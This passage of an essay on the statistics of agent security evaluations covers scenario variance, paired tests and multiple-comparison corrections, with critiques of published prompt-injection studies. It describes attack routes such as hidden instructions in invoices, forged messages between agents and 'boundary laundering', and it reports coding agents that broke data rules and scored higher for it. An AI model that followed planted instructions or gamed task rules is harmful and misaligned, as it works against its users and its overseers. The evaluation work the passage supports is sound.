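√((cost of a scenario/cost of a run) × (E[*ρ*(1 − *ρ*)]/*τ²*)).

With the company's figures, this is √(100 × 0.12/0.166), or between eight and nine. Six runs per scenario was therefore a reasonable choice. The study's weakness is that it has only five scenarios.

### The same mistake in psychology

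Psychologists have argued about this problem for half a century. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people recognise nouns faster than verbs, and tests 40 people on ten nouns and ten verbs. A conventional analysis treats the people as a random sample and the words as fixed. It can show that people in general recognise these ten nouns faster than these ten verbs, but the researcher wants a conclusion about nouns and verbs in general. If the ten nouns happen to be more familiar, the result may be significant even though nouns have no general advantage. Testing more people makes a false conclusion more likely, because the analysis becomes more sensitive to accidental differences between the two lists.

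Herbert Clark named this the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" in 1973. According to *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* (Raaijmakers and colleagues, 1999), his critique profoundly affected how researchers analysed experiments on language and memory. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments with no real effect. Tests that allowed for variation among people but not words, or among words but not people, could in extreme cases produce false positives at least ten times as often as intended. At that rate, a researcher who expected a false positive in one experiment out of 20 would get one in at least half of them.

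The fallacy persisted in other fields. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, a paper on brain-scanning experiments, observes that most researchers would distrust a comparison of five highly variable people with five others, but that many make essentially the same mistake with the pictures or words they show participants. The same caution applies to the purchasing company's five scenarios, which are also highly variable.

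In *The generalizability crisis*, the psychologist Tal Yarkoni extends the argument to everything that researchers mean to generalise over. He argues that they routinely allow for differences between people but rarely for differences in things like tasks or research sites, and so draw sweeping conclusions that have little to do with the quantities they calculated. Jahn's *The Generalizability Crisis Revisited* describes Yarkoni's main example, a replication of the "verbal overshadowing" effect, in which people who had described a criminal seen on video were later worse at recognising him than people who had done an unrelated task. The replication found a significant effect similar to the original one. Yarkoni objects that a significant result for the participants doesn't establish that the effect would appear with other videos or in other places.

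*There is no generalizability crisis* (2022), a published reply, disputes this diagnosis. It argues that science already has established ways of testing how far a claim extends, such as falsification, in which researchers state a general claim and then look for cases that break it. Falsification doesn't require a random sample of videos. The reply also objects that nobody can define the full set of ways to test a psychological concept, so it makes no sense to treat the tests researchers used as a sample from that set. Yarkoni had already answered an earlier critic, Daniel Lakens, in a post titled *Induction is not optional (if you're using inferential statistics)* (2020). The post argues that a researcher who reports a *p*-value is already generalising from a sample, whatever philosophy of science they prefer.

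The reply makes a fair point that also applies to agents. Nobody can define the set of all possible attacks either, so "the failure rate across all attacks" may not be a meaningful quantity. And if the company claims that the assistant obeys instructions it finds in documents, the company should look for documents whose instructions the assistant doesn't obey, which requires no random sampling. But this defence doesn't help anyone who reports a rate with a margin of error. The margin has to refer to some population, and if the evaluator has allowed only for variation between runs, that population is further runs of the same scenarios.

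Many psychologists now use mixed-effects models, which allow for several kinds of random variation at once. The tutorial *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?* recommends treating stimuli as a second random variable whenever the conclusion is meant to cover other stimuli of the same kind. The company could fit such a model with the scenario as a random effect. This would be better than pooling the runs, but the company would still have only five scenarios from which to estimate how much scenarios vary.

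### Scenarios that nobody drew at random

The variance formula assumes that the scenarios are independent random draws from the population. Milletarì and Kundu call this a modelling assumption and warn that it may not suit tasks that are deliberately selected or similar to one another.

The company's evaluators wrote their five scenarios by hand. The 19 points therefore describe how much the assistant's rate would vary if the company repeatedly drew five scenarios from a hypothetical pool as varied as these. They don't include error from differences between that pool and the company's real work.

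Selection can also distort *τ²* itself. Deliberately including one very easy and one very hard scenario will make the population look more varied than it is. Adjusting every scenario until the attacker wins 30 to 70 per cent of the time, as *Adaptive Adversaries* aimed to do, will make it look more uniform. True rates spread evenly over that range have a standard deviation of about 12 points, compared with the assistant's 41. The resulting standard error would be small only because the evaluators had removed most of the variation.

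Scenarios that share a template cause a different problem. Suppose the company copies each of its scenarios ten times and changes the supplier's name and the amount. It now has 50 scenarios, but they belong to five families, and a weakness to forged invoices will probably show up in all ten invoice scenarios. Milletarì and Kundu note that the same reasoning applies again at each higher level. With *F* families, *S* scenarios in each and *N* runs of each scenario, the variance is

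*φ²*/*F* + *τ²*/(*FS*) + E[*ρ*(1 − *ρ*)]/(*FSN*),

where *φ²* is the variance between families and *τ²* is now the variance between scenarios of the same family. Copying scenarios reduces the second and third terms but not the first. If the copies behave almost identically, most of the assistant's variation belongs to *φ²*, and the 50 scenarios are hardly better than the original five.

### How much identical runs differ

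Variation between scenarios is the larger problem for the assistant, but variation between runs is not small. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports the largest measurement of run-to-run variation, based on 60,000 complete attempts at programming tasks. The study tested three models, each at two temperature settings and with two programs connecting the model to its tools. It ran each configuration ten times on the same 500 tasks. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. Setting the temperature to zero didn't help, and some configurations still had standard deviations above 1.5 points. Pairs of runs often diverged within the first few per cent of their text.

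The scores vary by only a few points between runs because each is an average over 500 tasks, which hides most of the variation on individual tasks. One configuration solved 34.4 per cent of tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. This implies that E[*ρ*(1 − *ρ*)] is about 500 × 0.015², or 0.11, almost the same as for the purchasing assistant. With five tasks instead of 500, the standard deviation would have been about 15 points. Given five attempts, this agent would solve 53 per cent of tasks at least once but only 15.5 per cent every time, so the outcome would vary between attempts on more than a third of the tasks.

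In the same figures, going from one run to ten reduces the standard error for the benchmark's 500 tasks from 1.5 points to 0.5. For a wider population of similar tasks, it falls only from 2.1 to 1.6.

In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) found a more extreme contrast between a stable overall score and unstable results on individual test points. Their benchmark has 16 programming scenarios, each with a neutral and a rude simulated user, giving 32 test points. They ran one agent five times on each. It passed 15 points every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. Yet its overall quality score, which combines the pass rate with five ratings by a language model, had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a scale of 100 across the five runs.

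The paper describes the unstable test points as a small set, although they are half of the total, and takes the low variation as a sign that such a compact benchmark is stable. The same agent will get about the same score if it is rerun on the same 16 scenarios, but it might not get that score on another 16. Based on the published counts, the agent's average pass rate of 72.5 per cent has a standard error of about 3 percentage points for these 32 test points and nearly 6 for a population of similar ones. The second figure is probably too low, because it is calculated as if the two versions of each scenario were independent.

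At the other extreme, *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) used a single task, in which coding agents had to improve a program that predicts whether a flight will leave late. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka collected 584 runs and scored each resulting program by the chance that it ranks a late flight above one that left on time. In the main experiment, they ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each. The scores of identical runs typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107, which was larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst combinations' average scores. A comparison based on three runs of each combination put the weaker one ahead 28 to 44 per cent of the time. They calculate that an evaluator would need roughly 39 to 113 runs of each agent to resolve the differences they observed.

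So repetition is valuable when the question is about one task, and it also exposes rare behaviour. In 10 of the 312 runs in the main experiment, the agent broke the task's rules about data, and those runs included the seven highest scores. At that rate, a set of six runs would contain no violation about 82 per cent of the time. But the 52 runs of each combination all used the same flight records, so more repetitions could not have shown how well the programs would work on other flights. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested the finished programs on flights from a later year, only a third of the improvement remained.

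An automated search for attacks can be as erratic as the agents it tests. Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2025), in *Large Empirical Case Study*, adapted Go-Explore, an algorithm that keeps a record of promising situations and returns to explore from them, to look for hidden instructions that GPT-4o-mini would obey. Their abstract reports an eightfold spread due to the random seed, the number that starts the software's random choices. The study has 28 runs, but only ten of them vary the seed, using two versions of the algorithm with five seeds each. These are the numbers of suspicious episodes found:

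| Seed | Simple version | Detailed version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 42 | 2 | 16 |
| 123 | 0 | 0 |
| 456 | 1 | 1 |
| 789 | 3 | 4 |
| 1337 | 3 | 2 |
| **Average** | **1.8** | **4.6** |

The eightfold figure is the ratio between the two versions at one seed (16 to 2), not a spread across seeds. The table still supports the paper's warning against relying on a single seed. Without seed 42, both versions average exactly 1.75, so one lucky search accounts for the whole difference between them. The counts are also noisy because, by Bhatt and colleagues' estimate, 70 to 90 per cent of such findings are false alarms.

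Nearly all of the study's other experiments used only seed 42. One was taken as evidence that rewarding the algorithm for promising steps "collapsed" its exploration by 94 per cent, because findings fell from 16 to 1. Without those rewards, the detailed version found 0, 1, 4 and 2 with the other four seeds, so a result of 1 would have looked ordinary.

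## Comparing an assistant with a multi-agent system

The purchasing assistant failed 14 of its 30 runs and the multi-agent system failed 5. The company has to rule out two other explanations before it attributes the difference to the architecture. It may have tested the two systems under different conditions, or the difference may be due to chance. A statistical test can help rule out chance, but not a difference in test conditions.

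### Matching the conditions

A comparison of architectures should hold these conditions equal, or report how they differed:

| Condition | How a mismatch can create a false advantage |
| --- | --- |
| Underlying model | A newer model may resist attacks better in any architecture. |
| Tools and permissions | A system that cannot open web pages cannot obey the instruction in scenario 4. |
| Tokens and time | Three model calls offer more chances to notice a forged invoice than one does. A time limit may also stop a slow system before it reaches the attack. |
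| Attempts allowed | An attacker with more tries at one system will probably break it more often. |
| Scoring | A judge that reads only the final reply may miss a payment that one of the agents made earlier. |
| Usefulness on harmless tasks | A system that refuses everything never fails an attack. |

The company's study contains no harmless tasks, so its results don't show whether the checker recognises forged invoices or just blocks most payments. In the two payment scenarios, the assistant failed 11 of 12 runs. A checker that rejected 80 per cent of payments at random would cut those failures to about two, the same number as the multi-agent system had, but it would also reject 80 per cent of genuine invoices. To rule this out, the company should run both systems on the same scenarios with the attacks removed and report how often each completes the task.

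Real defences show this pattern. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Under one attack, an undefended agent obeyed the attacker 46 per cent of the time and finished its user's task 32 per cent of the time. With PromptGuard, a filter that discards any document it flags as suspicious, the agent obeyed the attacker only 0.24 per cent of the time, but it finished only 16 per cent of its tasks because the filter discarded data it needed. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), the defence with the lowest attack success rate on GPT-4o mini (5 per cent) allowed the agent to complete about a third of its tasks under attack. Another defence let through 12.5 per cent of attacks, but the agent completed 75 per cent of its tasks. A company that loses money on every unpaid invoice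 might reasonably prefer the second defence.

A low attack success rate can also come from incompetence. In tests of robots controlled by language models, *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) reports that a multi-agent system completed one task only 40 per cent of the time without any attack, which was less often than a single agent. A system that often can't carry out its user's instructions will probably have trouble with an attacker's instructions too. (The 40 per cent comes from only five runs.)

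Separate rates for usefulness and safety can still mislead, since an agent can serve both its user and the attacker in the same run. One agent tested by He and colleagues completed the user's task in 37 of 40 runs under attack and obeyed the attacker in 12, so it did both in at least nine. It is better to also report the share of runs in which the agent finished the task and ignored the attack.

Computation is harder to match, because a multi-agent system usually uses more of it. On questions that need several steps of reasoning, *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that single agents matched or beat multi-agent systems given the same number of thinking tokens (the text a model produces while reasoning before it answers). The result also depends on how many tokens both are given. *PACE* (2026), a review of such comparisons, describes an experiment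 by Tran and Kiela in which multi-agent systems led by about eight percentage points at 100 thinking tokens, where the single agent had to cut its reasoning short, but trailed at 500 tokens and above. These tests weren't adversarial, but differences in computation could easily affect the purchasing study too. It would be fairer to compare the multi-agent system with an assistant that must check each payment against the supplier's records before making it.

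Two identical systems can appear to differ in robustness if one is attacked more times than the other. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model resisted 87 per cent of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, but 66 per cent at the maximum budget. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar effect in a multi-agent system made up of a lead agent and several sub-agents. A prompt failed in all five trials, but succeeded in three of five when the researchers repeated it up to 15 times per trial.

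The same study shows why the scoring rule needs care. In a group chat of three agents, one revealed a secret and the other two did not repeat it. An evaluator could count this as a failure, because the secret got out, or as a success for the architecture, because it went no further. For the purchasing company, which score is right depends on who can read the agents' messages.

Both systems must also be tested on the same scenarios. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) reports that single-agent runs in an industrial benchmark used nearly twice as many tokens as multi-agent runs. This was because the two groups covered different tasks, and the single-agent group included the type that used the most tokens.

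Comparing two systems on identical attacks can still be unfair if the evaluator found the attacks by attacking one of the systems, as the replays in *Adaptive Adversaries* showed. *INFUSE* (2026) replayed attacks that had worked through one program for connecting a model to its tools through two other such programs, with the same models and tasks. Only 102 of 456 worked again, but this doesn't show that the other two programs are 78 per cent safer, because the attacks were selected for having worked through the first.

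Sometimes a difference in conditions is part of the design. The multi-agent system's fixed rule sends every payment to the checker, and nobody would remove the rule to make the comparison equal. If the company only wants to choose between two finished products, it can compare them as they are and report the differences. To learn whether separate agents help, it needs a third system that has the rule but not the separate agents.

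### Places to attack that a single assistant doesn't have

A multi-agent system can be safer than a single assistant against the attacks in a test and still have weaknesses that the test doesn't cover. For example, a planner agent might read an invoice containing a malicious instruction and pass a summary to a checker agent. The checker may treat the instruction as legitimate because the summary comes from another agent in the system, even if it would have rejected the same instruction in the invoice.

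*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) gave each agent in a multi-agent system its own copy of CaMeL, a defence that keeps untrusted data from controlling an agent's actions. This reduced the average attack success rate to 0.2 per cent. Every attack that still worked had crossed from one agent to another and arrived as trusted input, which the paper calls "boundary laundering". Extending the protection across the boundaries between agents stopped all of the attacks. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) lists 14 ways of attacking a multi-agent system that don't exist for a single model. *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) notes that exposure also depends on which agents see which information, and when.

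All five purchasing scenarios use attacks that apply equally to either system. None includes a forged message from the planner or a false claim that the checker has already approved a payment. The comparison therefore tests the multi-agent system's extra defence but not the extra ways it can be attacked. To test both, the company could give the same attackers equal time to look for each system's particular weaknesses, though the attacks would then differ between systems.

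### Two analyses of the same 60 runs

Suppose the conditions did match. The company can still analyse its results in two ways, and they give very different answers.

Fisher's exact test starts from the total of 19 failures in 60 runs. If the two systems were equally likely to fail, chance alone would decide how many of the 19 occurred in the assistant's 30 runs. A split at least as uneven as 14 to 5, in either direction, would happen about 2.5 per cent of the time. This probability is the *p*-value. At 0.025, it is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the difference is statistically significant.

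The test ignores which scenario each run came from. Shuffling the results only within each scenario is better, because the company fixed the number of runs that each system got. This lowers the *p*-value to about 0.014. The 95 per cent interval for the difference on these five scenarios is roughly 11 to 49 percentage points.

The other analysis pairs the systems by scenario and treats each scenario as one observation. The assistant's failure rate minus the multi-agent system's is 83, 67, 0, 0 and 0 points. The mean is 30 and the standard deviation is 41.5, so the standard error is

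41.5/√5 ≈ 18.6.

With the same multiplier as before, the 95 per cent *t* interval is

30 ± 2.78 × 18.6,

or about −22 to +82 points. The corresponding *p*-value is 0.18.

Both analyses are correct, but they address different questions. The pooled test, or preferably the version that shuffles within scenarios, assesses whether the multi-agent system would still fail less often if the company repeated these five scenarios many times. It very probably would. The paired interval assesses whether the multi-agent system would fail less often on average across other scenarios like these, and five scenarios are too few to tell. The company therefore can't conclude from *p* = 0.025 that multi-agent systems are safer for purchasing, because that result applies only to the five scenarios tested.

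Pairing usually makes the estimate more precise, because it removes the difficulty that the two systems have in common. Miller gives the formula

SE(difference) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2*r* × SE_A × SE_B),

where *r* is the correlation between the two systems' scores on the same items. For the purchasing study, the two standard errors are 19.3 and 5.3 points and *r* is 0.27. Pairing lowers the standard error from 20.0 to 18.6. The gain is small because the multi-agent system's failure rates barely vary between scenarios.

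The *t* interval assumes that the differences roughly follow a normal distribution, which is doubtful for 83, 67, 0, 0 and 0. A sign-flip test avoids this assumption. If the architecture makes no difference, each scenario was as likely to favour the multi-agent system as to favour the assistant by the same amount, so we can flip the sign of each difference and see how unusual the observed total is. Five scenarios have 2⁵ = 32 patterns of signs. Even if all five favoured the multi-agent system, one pattern would be that extreme in its favour and one in the assistant's, so the two-sided *p*-value could not be lower than

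2/32 = 0.0625.

A sign-flip test on five scenarios can't reach the 0.05 threshold, no matter how many times each scenario is run. With six scenarios, the p-value could be as low as 0.031, but only if all six results were in the same direction.

The company's actual *p*-value is much higher than the minimum possible. Flipping the sign of a zero difference changes nothing, so only scenarios 1 and 2 matter. Both can favour the multi-agent system, both can favour the assistant, or they can split in two ways. Two of these four equally likely patterns are as extreme as the real one, so the *p*-value is 0.5. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a free software library that runs this test and lists every pattern for up to 12 items.

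Near-copies of a scenario shouldn't count as separate observations in a comparison either. *Selecting and Composing Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes 2,160 runs across three systems, with 12 families of ten scenario variants for each system. Under each design, all ten variants in a family had the same outcome, so the study reports its results out of 12 families rather than 120 runs.

### How often a small study gets the direction wrong

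A directional result can point the wrong way, and we can calculate how often this happens.

Suppose that one system fails 30 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent, and that an evaluator observes 30 independent runs of each. On average, the first will fail nine times and the second six. But the better system will fail more often than the worse one in about 15 per cent of such studies, and the two will tie in another 8 per cent. (The usual normal approximation gives 18 per cent for the reversal, because it ignores ties.) If the evaluator has no other reason to favour either system, the one that comes out ahead is truly the better one about 84 per cent of the time. This is useful for a low-stakes decision, but it does not settle which system is better.

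Waiting for a significant result doesn't solve the problem, because any significant result from this study must exaggerate the true difference of 10 percentage points. With 30 runs of each system, the smallest significant difference under Fisher's test is six failures against none, or 20 points. With 15 failures in total, the expected number here, this rises to 12 against 3, or 30 points.

Gelman and Carlin (2014) named these two problems in *Beyond Power Calculations*. A Type S error is a significant result with the wrong sign, and a Type M error is one with the wrong magnitude. They measure Type M error by the exaggeration ratio, which is the average size of a significant estimate divided by the size of the true effect. They recommend using an effect size from outside the study to calculate the chance of a Type S error, the exaggeration ratio and the study's power (the chance that it finds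 a significant difference if there is one).

The following table does this for true failure rates of 30 and 20 per cent. The last two columns use the normal approximation:

| Runs of each system | Worse system looks better | Tie | Power | Exaggeration ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 15% | 8% | 15% | 2.7 |
| 100 | 4% | 2% | 38% | 1.6 |
| 290 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 80% | 1.1 |

Researchers conventionally aim for 80 per cent power, and here this takes about 290 runs of each system. The calculation is

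(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8)/0.1² ≈ 290,

where 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance threshold and 0.84 from the 80 per cent power.

The effect size has to come from outside the study because a small study's estimate is unreliable, especially if somebody noticed it because it was large. Gelman and Carlin give the example of a survey of almost 3,000 people, in which the most attractive parents were eight percentage points more likely than others to have a daughter as their first child (*p* = 0.015). Other research suggests that any real difference is well under one point. If it were 0.1 points, the survey would be far too small to measure it reliably, and a significant result would have the wrong sign 46 per cent of the time and be 77 times too large on average.

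These concepts have critics, including one of their inventors. In *More on my paper with John Carlin*, Gelman (2016) says he recommends the tools to others but wouldn't typically use them himself, because he doesn't want to summarise results by statistical significance at all. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that they have fewer uses than people think. It recommends reporting the smallest difference that would have been statistically significant in a study, and testing whether the effect exceeds some minimum that matters, not just zero.

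For small tests of agents, the Type S error is also limited because it covers only significant results. With 30 runs of each system, only about 1.4 per cent of significant results have the wrong sign. But evaluators who call a result directional usually report it whether or not it is significant, so the 15 per cent is more relevant to them. Testing against a minimum effect is also sensible. If the multi-agent system costs more to run and is worth buying only if it reduces the failure rate by at least 10 points, the company's interval of 11 to 49 narrowly passes for these five scenarios, but the interval for similar scenarios falls far short.

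The figures in the table assume that every run is independent, as would be the case if 30 randomly drawn scenarios were each run once. If the true average difference across similar scenarios were 10 points and the standard error were 18.6 points, the wrong system would come out ahead about 30 per cent of the time when the company repeated its design with five new scenarios.

To plan a larger paired study, the company can use another of Miller's formulas. The number of scenarios needed for 80 per cent power is

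(1.96 + 0.84)² × (*ω²* + *σ_A²*/*K* + *σ_B²*/*K*)/*δ²*.

Here *δ* is the true difference that the company wants to detect, *ω²* is the variance of the true differences between scenarios, *σ_A²* and *σ_B²* are the run-to-run variances of the two systems, and *K* is the number of runs of each scenario by each system. More runs reduce only the run-to-run part of the variance. The purchasing data give rough estimates of 0.127 for *ω²*, 0.12 for *σ_A²* and 0.15 for *σ_B²*. With six runs per scenario, the company would need about 15 scenarios to detect a difference of 30 points, 34 for 20 points and 135 for 10 points. The company would be unwise to plan for 30 points just because the first study found a difference of that size.

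Miller applies the formula to two models whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 and concludes that new evaluations should contain at least 1,000 questions. Miller seems to make an error in this example, stating that pairing reduces the variance by a third when the paper's formula gives a reduction of half. With that correction, detecting a difference of three points would take about 727 questions instead of 969.

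### Nineteen hijacked tasks against eleven

Developers often use automated tools to find attacks that work on an agent, then train the agent to resist them. *PIPETTE*, a paper by He and colleagues covered in Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (November 2026), compared two such tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on a small model, Qwen3-4B. PISmith succeeded at least once on 69 per cent of 560 practice tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33 per cent and collected 4,282. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each collection, then tried three new attacks on both copies, using the same 40 tasks. The copy trained on PISmith's larger collection did worse. The most successful attack hijacked it on 19 tasks, compared with 11 for the other copy.

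Since both copies faced the same tasks, the right test is a paired one. McNemar's exact test ignores the tasks on which both copies had the same result and treats each of the others as a coin flip. The published totals don't say how many tasks fall into each group. They only tell us that the PISmith copy lost eight more tasks than the other, and several combinations fit:

| Tasks lost only by the PISmith copy | Tasks lost only by the RL-Hammer copy | Two-sided *p* |
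| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 0 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.039 |
| 11 | 3 | 0.057 |
| 19 | 11 | 0.20 |

The result is therefore significant only if the RL-Hammer copy failed on at most two tasks where the other did not. An unpaired Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.11. Publishing the outcome of each task, in 40 lines, would settle whether the result is significant.

Even with the outcome of each task, other doubts would remain. The 19 and the 11 are each the highest count from three attacks, so they may come from different attacks. The 40 tasks also have limited variety, because they share only 17 malicious goals, and all ten tasks in one group have the same goal. Finally, retraining on the same attacks with a different random seed might produce a more or less robust copy, and testing a single copy on more tasks cannot measure that variation.

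The researchers chose the 40 tasks because simpler attacks had already worked on them against the untrained model. They describe the results as a stress test, not an estimate of how often attacks succeed across all available tasks. Help Net Security repeats this caveat and calls the evaluation "a small test". Choosing tasks already known to be vulnerable is reasonable for a comparison, but the 20-point gap would probably be smaller across ordinary tasks.

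The researchers repeated the comparison with a second model and a second training method:

| Model and training method | PISmith copy | RL-Hammer copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised training | 8 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised training | 5 of 40 | 6 of 40 |

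The PISmith copy did worse in three of four settings. Four fair coin flips would give at least three heads 31 per cent of the time, and in three of the settings the difference was only one or two tasks.

He and colleagues conclude only that a higher success rate in finding attacks does not guarantee a more robust agent after training. This needs less evidence than the claim that the larger collection made the agent weaker. PISmith broke twice as many practice tasks on Qwen3-4B, so even if the two trained copies were equally robust, that would suggest that this success rate is a poor guide to the quality of the training data. A rough 95 per cent interval for the gap between the two Qwen copies runs from the PISmith copy being 1 point better to 41 points worse, so a large benefit from the bigger collection is unlikely.

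The same 40 tasks are enough for a statistically generalisable result, not just a directional one, when the difference is large. The paper's own training method reduced the number of tasks on which one attack hijacked a larger Qwen model from 28 to 2. The exact *p*-value is below one in a million, regardless of how many of those 2 tasks were among the original 28.

### Many comparisons at once

The difference between 19 and 11 is also the largest of four. Even when there is no real difference, the largest of several will look impressive more often than one chosen in advance. If a researcher makes 20 independent comparisons between equally good systems, each with a 5 per cent false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false positive is 64 per cent, the same as for an attacker with 20 attempts.

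Holm's correction keeps the chance of any false positive across the set below 5 per cent. It sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest, then multiplies the smallest by the number of comparisons, the next by one fewer, and so on. If an adjusted value is lower than the one before it, the correction raises it to match. With four comparisons, the difference between 19 and 11 would remain significant only if the RL-Hammer copy lost no task that the other survived, which would give an adjusted *p*-value of 4 × 0.008 ≈ 0.03. A single such task would raise the adjusted value to about 0.09.

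The purchasing company would face the same problem if it tested each scenario separately. In scenario 1, the assistant failed all six runs and the multi-agent system failed one of six. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.015 for this scenario alone. Because the company has five scenarios to choose from, it needs Holm's correction, which raises the p-value to 0.076. This result is too weak to report as a proven advantage against hidden instructions. The company would not need the correction if it had named scenario 1 as its main comparison before running any tests.

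Leaderboards invite many comparisons, because a ranking of nine models implies 36 of them. Chandrahas reanalysed a published table of nine models' scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test with 14,042 questions. After Holm's correction for all 36 comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant:

| Neighbouring models | Gap in percentage points | Adjusted *p* |
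| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B | 1.3 | 0.065 |
| Llama 3 70B and Nemotron-4 340B | 1.0 | 0.065 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o | 0.8 | 0.065 |

The three adjusted values are identical because Holm's procedure carried the first one forward to the other two. Without adjustment, the *p*-values are about 0.017, 0.025 and 0.029, so each gap would have counted as significant if it had been the only one tested.

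The reanalysis may be too strict. The models' answers to individual questions are not public, so Chandrahas had to reconstruct them from the total scores and use an unpaired test. Models tend to get the same questions wrong, so a paired test on the real answers might well show significant differences between some of these neighbouring models. The source table also doesn't show whether one team tested all nine models in the same way or copied some scores from the developers' own reports. If the test conditions differed, they might explain even a highly significant gap, and correcting for multiple comparisons would not remove their effect.

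## How published comparisons of agent architectures hold up

In November 2025, Drammeh, an independent researcher, reported that a multi-agent system gave usable advice in all 116 of its runs, while a single assistant did so in only 2 of 115. The paper, *Multi-Agent LLM Orchestration Achieves Deterministic, High-Quality Decision Support for Incident Response*, counts 348 trials in total and describes the multi-agent system as ready for production. Chance variation between runs can't explain a gap that large. But the trials cover a very narrow range of cases, and the two systems differed in more than their architecture.

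### One incident, 348 times

All 348 trials in the study use the same non-adversarial incident. A login service starts failing after an update from version 2.3.0 to 2.4.0, and the system has to recommend what to do. The right answer is to go back to 2.3.0 and check the database connections. A third of the trials simulate a person reading dashboards and involve no language model, which leaves 116 runs of each of the two systems that use one. Drammeh excluded one assistant run that took 67 minutes.

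Because the study used a single scenario, nobody can estimate how much results vary between scenarios or calculate a margin of error for other incidents. The paper reports *p* < 0.001 and a Cohen's *d* (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation) of 18.2, where 0.8 usually counts as large. Both figures describe repetitions of the same incident, and *d* is so large mainly because the scores hardly vary.

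Software scored each answer from 0 to 1, with 40 per cent of the marks for feasibility, 30 for specificity and 30 for correctness. An answer above 0.5 counted as "actionable". Every answer from both systems got full marks for feasibility, so each scored at least 0.4. For specificity, the software searched for patterns such as version numbers and command names. For correctness, it calculated the share of words in a nine-word reference answer that appeared in each recommended action, and converted that share to one of five levels.

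This scoring doesn't reliably separate good advice from bad. The paper's example of a good action is "Rollback auth-service to v2.3.0 using kubectl rollout undo". It contains four of the nine words, so it scores 0.50 for correctness. If we change the version to 2.2.0, the action contains three of the nine words but still scores 0.50 for correctness and full marks for specificity, although an engineer who followed it would install the wrong version.

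The prompts weren't matched either. Both systems used TinyLlama, a small model with about a billion parameters, and the three "agents" were three calls to it with different instructions. The assistant's prompt asks for specific commands. The planner's prompt asks for commands, version numbers and configuration settings, and gives as an example kubectl, one of the command names that the scoring software looks for. The correct version number, 2.3.0, appears only in the multi-agent system's prompts. (As printed, it reaches the risk assessor, which runs last, so it is unclear how the planner knew it.)

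The results show that, for this incident and this model, three focused prompts that ask for version numbers produce far more specific answers than one prompt that doesn't. This is useful for writing prompts, but to find out whether separate agents help, Drammeh would have to give the assistant the same information and instructions as the agents. He also suggests that the benefits "transcend specific scenarios", which a test of one scenario can't show. He lists the single scenario and the lack of human scoring as limitations, and plans to add at least five incidents and ratings by 10 to 15 engineers.

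### Identical scores and deterministic behaviour

All 116 multi-agent runs scored 0.692. Drammeh calls this deterministic quality and argues that a company could base contractual promises on it. But he ran the model at a temperature of 0.7, so its text should vary from run to run.

The scores may be identical because the measure is coarse, since many different answers would get 0.692. The fixed random seed may also have made the system produce the same text 116 times, in which case the study has one observation of that system rather than 116. The coordinator, which is ordinary code, may also have standardised the final answers. The paper doesn't report how many of the 116 texts are distinct, but the outputs are public, so anyone could count them. The paper's example of a multi-agent answer would score about 0.667 under the stated rules, so its wording may differ from the text the software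 scored.

The assistant's scores were almost as uniform. Their average of 0.403 and standard deviation of 0.023 are what we would expect if 113 runs scored exactly 0.40 and the other two about 0.57. The assistant was consistently vague and probably got the same score in 98 per cent of runs, although the paper calls its results inconsistent.

Drammeh also takes the excluded 67-minute run as a sign that multi-agent systems tolerate faults better, because no multi-agent run hung. One hang in 116 runs against none in 116 is no evidence of a difference. By the rule of three, the multi-agent system could still hang in up to 2.6 per cent of runs, and each run makes three calls, any of which could fail.

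Taking a majority vote over several outputs can make a system more consistent. If each of five independent answers is right 80 per cent of the time, the majority is right 94 per cent of the time. But if each is right only 30 per cent of the time and the wrong answers agree, the majority is right 16 per cent of the time, so voting makes the system more consistent but less accurate.

Direct measurements suggest that repeated runs of the same evaluation can give different results, even at a temperature of zero. Reruns in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* differed by about four points at that setting, though part of the difference came from the random choice of which news items to poison. The paper treats gaps of only a few points as "indicative".

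### Whether extra agents help against attacks

*Poisoning Agentic Alpha* also compares multi-agent systems with a single assistant. Each system reads prices, news and social media posts, then decides whether to buy, sell or hold one of five assets. The test covers 61 trading days, or 305 combinations of asset and day. Attackers plant false news, hide instructions in posts or rewrite one analyst's objective. An attack succeeds if it changes the decision to the one the attacker wants. The success rate excludes days when the system would have made that decision anyway.

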